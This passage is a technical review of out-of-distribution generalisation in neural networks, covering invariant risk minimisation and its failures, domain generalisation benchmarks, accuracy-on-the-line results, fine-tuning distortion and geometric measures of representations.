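where R_e is the average loss in environment e.

Their main example has a cause and an effect of the quantity to predict, Y:

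- X₁ is random, with variance v.
- Y is X₁ plus noise of variance v.
- X₂ is Y plus noise of variance 1.

Suppose v is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. The best linear predictor from both inputs gives X₁ a weight of 1/(v + 1) and X₂ a weight of v/(v + 1). These weights are 0.09 and 0.91 in the first environment, and 0.05 and 0.95 in the second. Ordinary training therefore produces a predictor that relies almost entirely on X₂, and its predictions are far off in an environment where something else sets X₂ to a million. A predictor that uses X₁ alone has the same best weight, 1, in every environment.

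The constraint is hard to enforce exactly, since checking it means solving a separate optimisation problem for each environment. The practical version multiplies the network's output by a fixed number w = 1 and penalises any environment in which changing w would help:

Σ [R_e(Φ) + β (dR_e(w · Φ)/dw at w = 1)²]

Φ now stands for the whole predictor, and β sets the strength of the penalty. For a predictor that multiplies X₂ by a weight a, the derivative is zero at a = 0.952 in the first environment and at a = 0.976 in the second. The only weight that makes it zero in both is a = 0, so a strong penalty pushes the predictor away from X₂.

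Arjovsky and colleagues then tested the method on Colored MNIST, where colour predicts the label better than the digit's shape does in the training data, but the correlation between colour and label reverses in the test data.

| Network | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 70.8% | 66.9% |
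| Ordinary training on grey digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible from shape alone | 75% | 75% |

This is a large gain from just two training environments, but it depended on careful tuning. *Fishr* (2021) used a random search over 50 trials, which chose a penalty weight of about 91,000 and a warm-up of 190 steps before the penalty took full effect.

### Too few environments

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analysed when the method should be expected to work. In its model, each label produces invariant features, whose relation to the label never changes, and environmental features, whose relation to the label depends on the environment. The image is a function of both.

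If that function is linear, the method finds the right predictor only when there are more training environments than environmental features. Suppose there are two of each, and the environmental features are linked to the label with strengths of 2 and 1 in the first environment and 1 and 2 in the second, with equal noise in both features. The strength of each feature changes between environments, but their sum has a strength of 3 in both. A representation that includes the sum has the same best readout in both environments and predicts better than the invariant features alone, so it scores better on the objective. In a new environment with strengths of −2 and −1, the sum has a strength of −3, so its link to the label is reversed. A third training environment with strengths of 1 and 1 would have ruled out this representation, because the sum would have a strength of 2 there.

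Photographs probably have far more environmental features than any dataset has environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that in such cases a predictor that uses only environmental features can have a lower error on the training environments than the best invariant predictor.

With a non-linear function, extra environments do not help in the same way. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only the invariant features near the centres of the training environments, where almost all of the training data lie, and all the features elsewhere. With 1,000 environmental features, the share of training data outside those regions can be less than one in ten trillion, so the penalty is almost zero. In a sufficiently different environment, nearly all the data fall outside the regions, and the predictor behaves like an ordinary one. If the environmental features reverse their relation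 to the label there, almost every prediction is wrong.

Like the look-up encoder that broke the original compression bound, this predictor proves that the objective permits a bad solution, but not that training finds one. To find this one, a network would have to learn an abrupt switch at the edge of its training data, which gradient descent may well not do. The linear result is more worrying in practice, because its bad solution is simple and has a lower training loss.

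### When the shape settles the label

Invariant risk minimisation also fails when the invariant features determine the label completely. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) points out that Colored MNIST is unusual. Because a quarter of its labels are flipped at random, colour provides information about the label that shape does not. On a variant where the digit's shape contains all the information the image has about the label, invariant risk minimisation did no better than ordinary training. Most datasets that people label by looking at the pictures are closer to this variant.

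Suppose that shape is 0 or 1 and always equals the label, and that colour is also 0 or 1 but equals the label only 90% of the time. A classifier gives shape a weight of 1 and colour a weight of 0.5, and predicts 1 if the weighted sum is above 0.75. It makes no errors in any training environment, so no other readout can beat it and it satisfies the invariance constraint. But if a new environment contains a colour value of −2, an input with shape 1 has a weighted sum of 0 and is misclassified. If the threshold is always half the sum of the two weights, as it is here, any colour weight between −1 and 1 also satisfies the constraint, and adding more environments of the same kind rules out none of these classifiers.

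Ahuja and colleagues add an information bottleneck, which favours the representation that carries the least information. In the example, a total that includes colour takes four different values and carries 1.47 bits, while shape alone carries 1 bit, so the bottleneck removes colour. The bottleneck alone would not be enough on the original Colored MNIST, where colour is the better predictor and carries no more bits than shape. Ahuja and colleagues prove that, for linear classifiers, combining the bottleneck with the invariance constraint works in both situations, provided that the invariant features take the same range of values in training as in the new environments. Without that overlap, no method can guarantee success, since many boundaries separate the training examples equally well. The theorem supports the minimality argument after a distribution shift, but only in combination with data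 from several environments.

### Ordinary training on the benchmarks

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who also co-wrote the invariant risk minimisation paper, later tested such methods in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). They built DomainBed, which compares nine algorithms on seven datasets, each with several domains. The networks train without any data from the target domain, not even unlabelled images. Ordinary training on the pooled data, when carefully implemented, performed as well as the best methods on every dataset.

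Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. Searching over 50 settings is of little use if only the target labels can show which is best. For cases with unlabelled target data, Ganin and colleagues used the adapted classifier to label the target examples, trained a second classifier on those labels, and kept the settings whose second classifier did best on held-out source data. This rule can't be used in DomainBed, which allows no target data during training, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three selection rules.

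Tables in recent papers still show the same pattern. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) reports results on PACS, a set of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* (2025) reports results on DomainNet, which has six styles of image. Both sets of results give the average accuracy on a style absent from training.

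| Method | What it tries to equalise across domains | PACS | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | nothing | 85.5% | 44.0% |
| CORAL | feature statistics | 86.2% | 41.5% |
| DANN (domain-adversarial) | feature distribution | 83.7% | 38.3% |
| CDANN | feature distribution within each class | 82.6% | 38.3% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | best readout | 83.5% | 33.9% |

These tables appear to reprint older runs, possibly with different training recipes, so differences of two or three points mean little. The ten-point gap between ordinary training and invariant risk minimisation on DomainNet is harder to dismiss. CDANN aims for invariance within each class, which avoids the problem of unequal label proportions, but it did no better than DANN.

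*Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) compares training objectives for networks that recognise activities from phone sensors. No alternative significantly beat ordinary training in either of the two test settings, and several were significantly worse in one of them. The best alternative, ERM++, is a refined version of ordinary training. It gained 0.8 points on average, which was not significant, and beat the plain version in 52.9% of runs. The results also depended on the architecture, with gains of 2.3 and 2.0 points on two networks and most of the losses on a third.

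### A failure of the principle or of the methods

The clearest evidence for the principle comes from the network given only grey digits, which is invariant to colour by construction and came within two points of the ceiling on Colored MNIST. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) repeated the comparison on another coloured version of MNIST, dividing the data into environments in two ways. In one, the two colours of each label appeared in a 60:40 ratio in the first environment and a 40:60 ratio in the second. Invariant risk minimisation never beat ordinary training, but the network given grey images worked perfectly, so invariance to colour was enough to solve the task and the method failed to produce it. Kamath and colleagues also found that the practical penalty can fail, most clearly in variants of Colored MNIST where colour is the feature with the stable link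 to the label.

The benchmark results are weaker evidence on this point because they compare the networks' accuracy, not their invariance. Ordinary training on several domains may already produce much of the available invariance, just as Jang and colleagues' networks became more invariant to blur when more categories appeared blurred. Arjovsky and colleagues themselves expected ordinary training to do well when people label images by looking at them. In that case, the rule from image to label is nearly the same everywhere, so a constraint that keeps it stable adds little.

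Other results count against particular forms of invariance as a goal. Identical feature distributions are the wrong target whenever label proportions differ between domains, and the denoising features transferred well even though they made the domains easier to tell apart. Sometimes even the best readout differs between domains. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) considers cases where the same input should get different labels in different domains, as when two groups of readers disagree about whether a sentence is offensive. It proves that pooled training is suboptimal in these cases and that a predictor that uses information about the domain, and so is deliberately not invariant, does strictly better.

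So most of these failures come from the methods, or from the kind of invariance they aim for. They still weaken the case that invariance explains generalisation, because training for it, the most direct intervention, has not produced reliable gains on natural images. A better test would measure, in the same networks, how much each method changed the representation's invariance to a known nuisance factor and whether accuracy on the new domain changed with it.

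## Whether representation quality predicts accuracy under distribution shift

Training for invariance has rarely beaten ordinary training, but measuring representations could still help people choose between trained networks. Someone who wants to use a classifier in a new hospital usually has no labelled images from there, so they have to choose using something measured beforehand. The obvious candidate is accuracy on held-out data from the training distribution. A measure of the representation is worth computing only if it improves on predictions made from held-out accuracy, and on many shifts those predictions leave very little room for improvement.

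### Accuracy on the line

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) trained more than 3,000 models and tested each one on its training distribution and on shifted data. The models ranged from nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests to convolutional networks and vision transformers. The paper compared the two accuracies after applying the probit transform Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2.

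The models often fell close to a straight line on this scale. R² in the table is the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for.

| Training data | Shifted data | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected test set | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same classes drawn from ImageNet | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | the same photographs with artificial fog | 0.990 |
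| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002 to 2013 | later years, worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, networks pretrained on ImageNet | cameras in new places | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, networks trained from scratch | cameras in new places | 0.536 |
| CIFAR-10 | the same photographs with Gaussian noise | 0.44 |

Accuracy usually fell, but one could predict the size of the drop from the line relating accuracy before and after the shift. For CIFAR-10.2, changing a model's size, regularisation, training time or number of training images moved it along this line.

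Miller and colleagues show how such lines can arise. Suppose two equally common classes have centres μ and −μ in d dimensions, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier that reads the input along a direction θ of length 1 has accuracy Φ(θ·μ/σ). Now let the shift move the centre to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction, and change the noise to γσ. Then

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + (β/γσ) θ·Δ

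In many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction chosen independently of it, so θ·Δ is about 1/√d. All the classifiers therefore lie near one line with slope α/γ. If the slope is 0.7, a classifier with 95% accuracy on the old distribution has 87.5% on the new one, and a classifier with 90% has 81.5%.

The derivation requires the shift to be unrelated to what the classifiers learned. When test images show cows on beaches, the shift changes the background, a feature that many networks rely on, so the last term need not be small.

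The R² values also depend on how widely the models' accuracies vary. A line can fit very well across a set that includes both random forests and modern networks, yet be little help in predicting which of two networks that both score 95% will do better under shift. People choosing a network are usually comparing ones with similar accuracy.

### Shifts that break the line

The clearest exception in Miller and colleagues' study is Camelyon17, a tumour-detection dataset of tissue slides. Networks with 95% accuracy on slides from the training hospitals scored between about 50% (chance) and 95% on slides from a new hospital. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation. Strong data augmentation reduced it, but pretraining on ImageNet did not improve the correlation between the two accuracies.

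Gaussian noise weakens the linear relationship between accuracy on clean and noisy images because photographs vary much more in some directions of pixel space than in others, while ordinary noise varies equally in all of them. A network can respond strongly to directions in which photographs barely vary without losing accuracy on clean images, so networks with similar clean accuracy can differ in their accuracy on noisy images. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same covariance as the photographs, R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

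Accuracy under distribution shift can also fall as accuracy on the training distribution rises. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, studied ten networks for Camelyon17 that differed only in their random seed. They froze each network and replaced its readout with new ones trained for 1 to 10 epochs with ten seeds, which gave 1,000 classifiers. Within almost every network, readouts with higher accuracy on the training hospitals had lower accuracy on the new hospital. Accuracy on the training hospitals varied very little, so the researchers also trained sets of 24 readouts with a penalty that made them rely on different features. These readouts varied more in accuracy, which made the pattern clear. As accuracy on the training hospitals increased, accuracy on the new hospital first rose and then fell.

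Pooling the ordinary readouts from all ten networks, and keeping only those trained for 10 epochs, hid the inverse relationship completely. These readouts had almost equal accuracy on the training hospitals but very different accuracy on the new one, so they formed a vertical line when plotted. Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed inverse relationships because they sampled models in this way. They found inverse relationships, to varying degrees, on four of five further datasets, including Waterbirds, where the epoch with the best in-distribution accuracy was not the one with the best accuracy under shift.

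Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, derived conditions under which a shift reveals a network's reliance on spurious features, and showed that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most leading benchmarks still show accuracy on the line, so they probably do not test for spurious features. This makes the DomainBed results weaker evidence against training for invariance, because removing spurious features cannot improve accuracy much on benchmarks where those features do no harm.

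Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a case that such benchmarks would miss. A model trained to recognise collapsed lungs learned to look for chest tubes, which doctors insert after the diagnosis, so it would fail on undiagnosed patients.

Even a benchmark with a good line can contain many images on which better networks do worse. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for them in four steps:

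1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied networks on the training domains.
2. Record which networks classify each image from the new domain correctly.
3. Using some of the networks, select a fixed number of images on which accuracy correlates as negatively as possible with accuracy on the training distribution.
4. Measure the correlation again on networks that played no part in the selection.

| New data | Examples | Largest subset with correlation below −0.3 | Networks |
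|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 1,800 |
| Tumour slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 944 |
| Tumour slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 944 |
| Online comments (toxic or not) | 52,823 | 25,000 | 710 |
| Wildlife photographs from a new place | 6,122 | 1,500 | 2,980 |
| Photographs from another collection (VLCS) | 2,656 | 800 | 4,200 |
| Sketches (PACS) | 3,929 | 250 | 2,804 |

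On the X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over the whole set but −0.60 on the subset of 55,000 images. Since the subset holds 77% of the images, the overall gains must come from the other 23%. For example, if a better network loses one point on the subset and gains ten on the rest, its total accuracy rises by 1.5 points.

Selecting images by the result they give is risky, but using separate networks in step 4 guards against pure chance. Randomly chosen subsets kept the strong positive correlation, and the images that networks misclassified most often gave only a weak one, so the selected subsets are not just the hard images. Wrong labels could still explain some of the small subsets, because a better network is more likely to name the true class, which is scored as an error when the label is wrong. This explanation is unlikely for a subset that contains three quarters of a dataset.

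### Readout or representation

When a network fails after a distribution shift, its representation may have lost the necessary information, or its readout may be using the wrong part of the representation. The remedy depends on which has happened, since training a new readout takes much less compute than training a new representation.

A simplified Waterbirds network might have a representation with one unit for the bird's shape and one for the background. In training, shape matches the label 90% of the time and background 95% of the time, with independent errors. The best readout weights each unit by the logarithm of its odds of being right, which gives ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.2 for shape and ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.9 for background. Because background has the larger weight, it determines the prediction whenever the two units disagree. The readout is therefore right 95% of the time on the training distribution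 but always wrong when the background is misleading.

If we fit a new readout to data in which each kind of bird is equally common over land and water, the background predicts the bird correctly only half the time. Its weight becomes ln(0.5/0.5) = 0, and accuracy is 90% over every background, although the representation has not changed. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) makes the general claim that an ordinary network often learns the right features along with the spurious ones and needs only a new readout. The method requires a balanced set, so someone has to know which feature is spurious and label the examples accordingly. It also cannot restore a feature that the network never learned, such as the digit shapes that Jacobsen and colleagues' network ignored in favour of a planted pixel.

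Teney and colleagues' experiment fits both explanations. Readouts that shared one frozen representation differed in accuracy on the new hospital, so the readout matters. But the accuracy that readouts could reach there also varied between the ten frozen networks, which had similar accuracy on the training hospitals. Random seeds had therefore produced differences between representations that did not show up in ordinary test accuracy.

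Galstyan (2022), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, measured how much each kind of failure contributes to the total error of networks trained to generalise across domains. Many algorithms made the representation invariant across the training domains but not on unseen ones, and the more invariant it was on the unseen domains, the lower the error. This is some of the best evidence that invariance matters after a shift, because the study measured invariance on the unseen domains themselves. The frequent failure of invariance to carry over may also explain the poor results of invariance training.

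In other cases, invariance rose on all domains, including unseen ones, but the representations of the unseen domains got worse. A constant representation is the extreme case. Galstyan also found that holding the representation fixed isolates the failures caused by a non-invariant readout.

### Fine-tuning can damage a good representation

Many classifiers now start from a network pretrained on a large dataset and are then fine-tuned, meaning that every layer is trained further on the new task. If the pretrained representation already suits both the training distribution and the shifted one, fine-tuning can reduce accuracy on the shifted one. Kumar and colleagues described this in 2022 as a distortion of the pretrained features.

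A network with three weights shows how it works. The input has two parts, such as evidence of a wing in a photograph (x₁) and evidence of a wing in a sketch (x₂). The representation is a single number, h = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, and the prediction is v·h. The correct prediction is 1 for a wing of either kind. Pretraining has set b₁ = b₂ = 1, so both kinds of evidence count equally. The training data contain only photographs, with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, and the new readout weight v starts at 0.

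- Fitting only the readout gives v = 1. The prediction is 1 for photographs and 1 for sketches.
- Fine-tuning everything changes v and b₁ together until v·b₁ = 1. With very small steps, gradient descent keeps v² − b₁² constant at −1, so it ends at v = 0.79 and b₁ = 1.27. Nothing changes b₂, because x₂ is always 0 in training. The prediction is 1 for photographs but 0.79 for sketches.

Both networks fit the training data perfectly, and testing them on held-out photographs would not reveal a difference. But fine-tuning changed the features of familiar inputs and not those of unfamiliar ones. Fitting the readout before fine-tuning avoids this damage here, because the training error is already zero when fine-tuning begins, leaving nothing to correct.

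Evidence from real networks is mixed. Miller and colleagues applied ImageNet classifiers to CIFAR-10 images without further training, by restricting their answers to the matching classes. These classifiers lost less accuracy on newly collected test sets than predicted by the usual line relating accuracy before and after a shift. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, ImageNet networks returned to the line, although they were more accurate on both the original and new test sets than networks trained from scratch. According to Teney and colleagues, Andreassen and colleagues also saw pretrained networks start above the line and drift back to it during fine-tuning. Fine-tuning therefore removed a robustness advantage relative to ordinary accuracy, but did not necessarily lower accuracy after the shift.

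On the wildlife photographs, fine-tuned ImageNet networks followed a different line from networks trained from scratch, and the strength of the weight penalty also affected the relationship. Miller and colleagues suggest that networks learn invariance to viewpoint from ImageNet, and that this helps with cameras in new places but not with satellite images, which are always taken from directly above. This is a reasonable guess, but they did not measure the invariance, which would have been an easy way to test it.

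### The shape of class manifolds

When two networks are equally accurate on the training distribution, the shape of their representations might show which will be more accurate under distribution shift. Effective invariance tracked accuracy on shifted test sets, but measuring it requires unlabelled images from those sets. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, looked for measures that need only the original data.

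They begin with the class manifold, the region that one class's representations fill in the last hidden layer. For two classes, they project the representations onto a random subspace with N dimensions and check whether a plane still separates the classes. The smallest N for which this succeeds at least half the time measures how well separated the classes are, and lower is better. For P classes, the theory splits it into three quantities:

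N = P · D / [Ψ · (1 + 1/R²)]

- D is the dimension of the manifolds, counting mainly the points that matter for separating the classes. Chou and colleagues call it the effective dimension, but it is a different quantity from Yadav's.
- R is the radius, the spread within a class relative to the distance of its centre from the origin.
- Ψ, the utility, lies between 0 and 1. It is low when a network has squeezed its classes more tightly than separating them requires.

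The utility Ψ approaches zero as clusters shrink to points, as in neural collapse. Suppose the network halves the radius from 0.1 to 0.05. The factor 1 + 1/R² rises from 101 to 401, which by itself would cut N to about a quarter. But N hardly changes, because two tiny clusters are already about as easy to separate as two points. If the dimension stays the same, Ψ must therefore fall to about a quarter of its old value.

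Chou and colleagues trained five convolutional designs on CIFAR-10, each with four learning rates, four strengths of weight penalty, three seeds and two optimisers. Every network fitted at least 99% of the training images and had a test accuracy between 88% and 95%. They then froze each network, fitted a linear probe to the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, none of which is in CIFAR-10, and recorded the probe's test accuracy. They repeated the test on small versions of ImageNet photographs.

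CIFAR-10 test accuracy correlated only weakly and inconsistently with the probe's accuracy on the new classes. Networks with higher manifold dimension and higher utility on CIFAR-10 did consistently better on the new classes, across architectures, depths and optimisers. The same was true of a simpler measure, the participation ratio, which is Yadav's effective dimension computed within each class. Measuring the manifolds on training images worked about as well as using test images. The degree of neural collapse and scores based on the networks' confidence were less reliable predictors.

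Manifold dimension predicts generalisation better than test accuracy does in this comparison. However, the networks all had similar test accuracy, which left little variation to correlate with anything. Test accuracy does better over a wider range. Miller and colleagues describe a study by Kornblith and colleagues which found that ImageNet accuracy rises linearly with accuracy on new tasks after fine-tuning. Manifold dimension also predicts generalisation only among networks that have learned useful features. Networks with random weights have very high manifold dimension and generalise badly.

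The measures also did not carry over to other kinds of shift. When Chou and colleagues tested the same networks on CIFAR-10 images corrupted by noise, fog or brightness changes, ordinary test accuracy was the strongest predictor, though not always a good one. The geometry varied with the type of corruption. Their evidence is therefore limited to new classes and does not support a general measure of robustness.

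### Older and newer ImageNet weights

Chou and colleagues then tested the measures on widely used pretrained networks. PyTorch offers two sets of weights for many ImageNet architectures, and the newer set always has higher ImageNet accuracy, usually because of a better training recipe. For 20 architectures, they measured manifold dimension and utility on ImageNet and predicted that the set with higher values of both would transfer better. They made no prediction if the two measures disagreed or the difference was within the measurement error. They then trained linear probes on nine other datasets, including flowers, cars, aircraft, pets, textures and skin lesions.

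The table gives three of the architectures. All figures for accuracy are percentages.

| Network | Weights | ImageNet | Dimension | Utility | Flowers | Cars | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegNet-Y 800MF | older | 76.4 | 11.3 | 0.937 | 86.3 | 52.9 | 42.3 |
| RegNet-Y 800MF | newer | 78.8 | 9.4 | 0.913 | 79.5 | 43.4 | 30.1 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | older | 78.5 | 9.2 | 0.914 | 81.1 | 42.3 | 27.6 |
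| Wide ResNet-50 | newer | 81.6 | 10.6 | 0.925 | 82.3 | 47.5 | 28.0 |
| ViT-H/14 | older | 85.7 | 9.9 | 0.946 | 99.6 | 85.5 | 46.9 |
| ViT-H/14 | newer | 88.6 | 8.3 | 0.907 | 99.6 | 88.9 | 55.2 |

The RegNet's newer weights were better on ImageNet but much worse at telling aircraft apart, as their geometry suggested. The Wide ResNet was the only architecture whose newer weights had higher dimension and utility than its older ones, and they transferred better. The geometric prediction was wrong on almost every dataset for ViT-H/14, the largest vision transformer.

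Overall, the predictions were right in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%). Chou and colleagues compare this with 37% for choosing the weights with the higher ImageNet accuracy. That is 67 of 180 comparisons, so it appears to cover all 20 architectures, including those without a prediction. In their results for the same 126 comparisons, choosing by ImageNet accuracy was right in 40 (32%).

But the newer weights always have higher ImageNet accuracy, and always choosing the older ones would have been right in 85 of the 126 comparisons, or 67%. The geometric measures beat this rule by only seven comparisons, all from the Wide ResNet. Several other measures, alone or in pairs, scored between 62% and 76%, and some slightly beat the chosen pair. Also, eight of the 14 architectures are RegNets, which probably share much of their training recipe. The experiment is strong evidence that higher ImageNet accuracy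 can come with worse transfer, but much weaker evidence that manifold dimension and utility identify when this happens.

The three vision transformers also provide a test of fine-tuning. Their older weights are a frozen pretrained network with a linear readout fitted on ImageNet, while the newer ones come from fine-tuning the whole network. In all three, fine-tuning raised ImageNet accuracy by about three points and lowered manifold dimension. The smallest transformer did worse on seven of the nine new datasets after fine-tuning, whereas the largest did better on seven. So compressing the class manifolds through fine-tuning did not always come with a worse representation for other tasks.

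When Chou and colleagues fine-tuned whole networks on flowers or cars, the older and newer weights reached similar accuracy, though the older ones sometimes learned faster at first. A richer representation therefore helps most when it is kept frozen or there is little time to train.

### What late layers discard

Studies of single networks have found that compression can hurt transfer. According to Chou and colleagues, Masarczyk and colleagues (2023) and Harun and colleagues (2024) placed linear probes for new data at successive layers. In the later layers, the probes became less accurate as the numerical rank of the representations of the new data fell. Numerical rank is the number of directions with at least a thousandth of the variance of the strongest one. They call this the tunnel effect, because the late layers pass on the information needed for the training task and lose much of the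 rest. Harun and colleagues (2025) linked the degree of neural collapse across layers to performance on new data.

Galanti and colleagues (2022) seem to have found that neural collapse carried over to new images and even to new classes, provided that training covered enough classes with many examples of each. If images of a new class also form a tight cluster, a few labelled examples should be enough to learn that class.

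Both findings can be true, because discarding detail hurts accuracy on a new task only if that task needs the detail. Suppose a network has learned to distinguish trucks from nine other classes and has collapsed completely, so that all training images of a class map to the same point. The ten points span only nine dimensions, and pickup trucks and fire engines share a point, so a probe cannot separate them. A network trained on 1,000 classes can use up to 999 dimensions, and the features that separate so many classes are more likely to include the ones that a new class needs.

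A single experiment with ImageNet weights shows this effect. In ten convolutional architectures, the newer weights had lower manifold dimension and lower utility. With them, accuracy fell by an average of 14 points on aircraft models but rose by half a point on cat and dog breeds. ImageNet's classes include more than a hundred dog breeds and only a few kinds of aircraft, so training on it preserves the details that distinguish breeds but does little to preserve those that distinguish airliners.

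This also explains why Ansuini and colleagues could find lower intrinsic dimension in networks with lower ImageNet error, although lower manifold dimension goes with poorer transfer. They measured dimension on the classes the networks were trained to recognise. Variation within those classes is mostly noise for that task, but some of it helps distinguish new classes. Zhu and colleagues (2023) found that training networks to keep their features varied and uncorrelated improved performance on shifted images and videos.

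A fall in rank from layer to layer can be used to decide where in a given network to place a probe. But a network with a lower rank in its last layer than another won't necessarily transfer worse, because the two may also differ in what their remaining directions represent. When Chou and colleagues compared whole networks, numerical rank did predict transfer in most settings but failed in a few, such as a 19-layer VGG trained with one of the two optimisers.

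### Graphs of neighbouring images

Hazratian and Zia (2026), in *Representation Geometry as a Diagnostic for Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, compared copies of one network saved at different points in training, mainly a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. For each copy, they built one graph per class by connecting two images of that class if each was among the other's k nearest neighbours. They then computed two quantities.

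The first measure describes how tangled the graph is as a whole. It is the logarithm of the product of the non-zero eigenvalues of the graph's normalised Laplacian, a matrix that encodes which images are connected and how strongly. If each image's number of connections is fixed, the measure grows with the number of spanning trees, which are the different ways to link all the images without making a loop. Three images connected in a row have one spanning tree and a value of ln 2 ≈ 0.69, while three connected in a triangle have three spanning trees and a value of ln 2.25 ≈ 0.81.

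The second, Ollivier-Ricci curvature, measures how much neighbouring images share their own neighbours. For two connected images u and v,

κ(u, v) = 1 − (cost of moving u's neighbours onto v's neighbours) / (distance from u to v)

In the triangle, u's neighbours are v and w, while v's are u and w. Half of the weight is already in the right place and the other half moves one step, so the average distance moved and the curvature are both 0.5. If u and v each have two other neighbours, with no connection between the two groups, the smallest possible average distance is 5/3 and the curvature is −2/3. High curvature means a tightly knit neighbourhood, in which a small disturbance should leave an image among others of its class.

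On CIFAR-10.1, another newly collected test set, copies with less tangled graphs were more accurate (rank correlation −0.88), as were copies with higher curvature (correlation 0.68). Shuffling the labels or features or rewiring the graphs removed the correlations or changed their sign, but rotating the representation, which leaves distances unchanged, largely preserved them. The measures therefore depend on how images of a class are arranged. The link with accuracy was also stronger for more severe corruptions.

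However, simpler quantities did just as well. The average length of the representation vectors correlated with accuracy at −0.91, and anisotropy, which measures how strongly the representations concentrate in a few directions, correlated at 0.93. Hazratian and Zia do not report how well ordinary test accuracy would have done, although it is the most important baseline.

Comparing checkpoints from one training run is also difficult because accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 rises during training, so anything else that changes steadily with time will correlate with it, even if the two are otherwise unrelated. In the selection test, the best checkpoint came from epoch 199, with 89.8% accuracy. The tangling measure selected it, but so would a rule of always taking a very late checkpoint. Curvature selected epoch 60, with 71.3%, and a score that combined the two measures selected epoch 160, with 86.3%. The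 combined score was meant to be more stable, but the checkpoint it selected was 3.5 points less accurate than the best.

A harder test used corrupted images from Tiny ImageNet. The best checkpoint came from epoch 40, so training for longer would not have found it. The measures chose checkpoints from epochs 20 and 60, which came within 0.6 points of the best accuracy of 33.0%. This result is more encouraging, but it means little if all the checkpoints were about equally accurate.

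In these results, simple, concentrated class structure went with higher accuracy on new or corrupted images of familiar classes, whereas in the results on new classes, richer class structure went with higher accuracy. Ignoring how cats differ helps a network recognise a blurred cat, for example, but does not help it learn to tell breeds apart. The same geometric measure can therefore go with higher accuracy under one shift and lower accuracy under another, so its interpretation depends on which shift is expected.

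A follow-up method, *TopoGeoScore* (2026), combines measures of this type with counts of higher-order holes in the graphs. In its main CIFAR tests, it chose copies as good as the best available. *TopoGeoScore* acknowledges that a score computed only from the original data cannot detect a shift that leaves no trace in those data. For example, a network that relies on the background gets the same score whether the cows in the new data stand on grass or on sand.

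### Language models

Accuracy on the training distribution is an unreliable guide to accuracy under shift for text too. When Salaudeen and colleagues tested models ranging from BERT to GPT-2, those that were more accurate on the training distribution did worse on 25,000 online comments, which made up almost half of the shifted set. Teney and colleagues found inverse relationships between the two accuracies in published results on three benchmarks for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They found a positive relationship for question answering, where the shifts were milder. They also cite McCoy and colleagues, who trained copies of BERT from different seeds and found that the copies had similar accuracy on MNLI, a standard inference dataset, but very different accuracy on HANS, a test set built to expose shortcuts such as judging by shared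 words.

Such copies are a natural test of whether a measure is useful, because ordinary accuracy does not distinguish them. So far there is little direct evidence that geometric measures can distinguish them either. *TopoGeoScore* reports supporting evidence on the shift from MNLI to HANS, but from a small set of models. Chou and colleagues studied only images and leave language to future work.

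Yadav studied text models but did not test them on shifted data. In four models fine-tuned on MNLI, a higher effective dimension in the last layer went with lower accuracy (correlation −0.94), as it had in the eight sentiment classifiers. Four models are very few, however, and they differ greatly in size. The study did not measure the accuracy of its 15 text-generating models, so they provide no evidence on this question.
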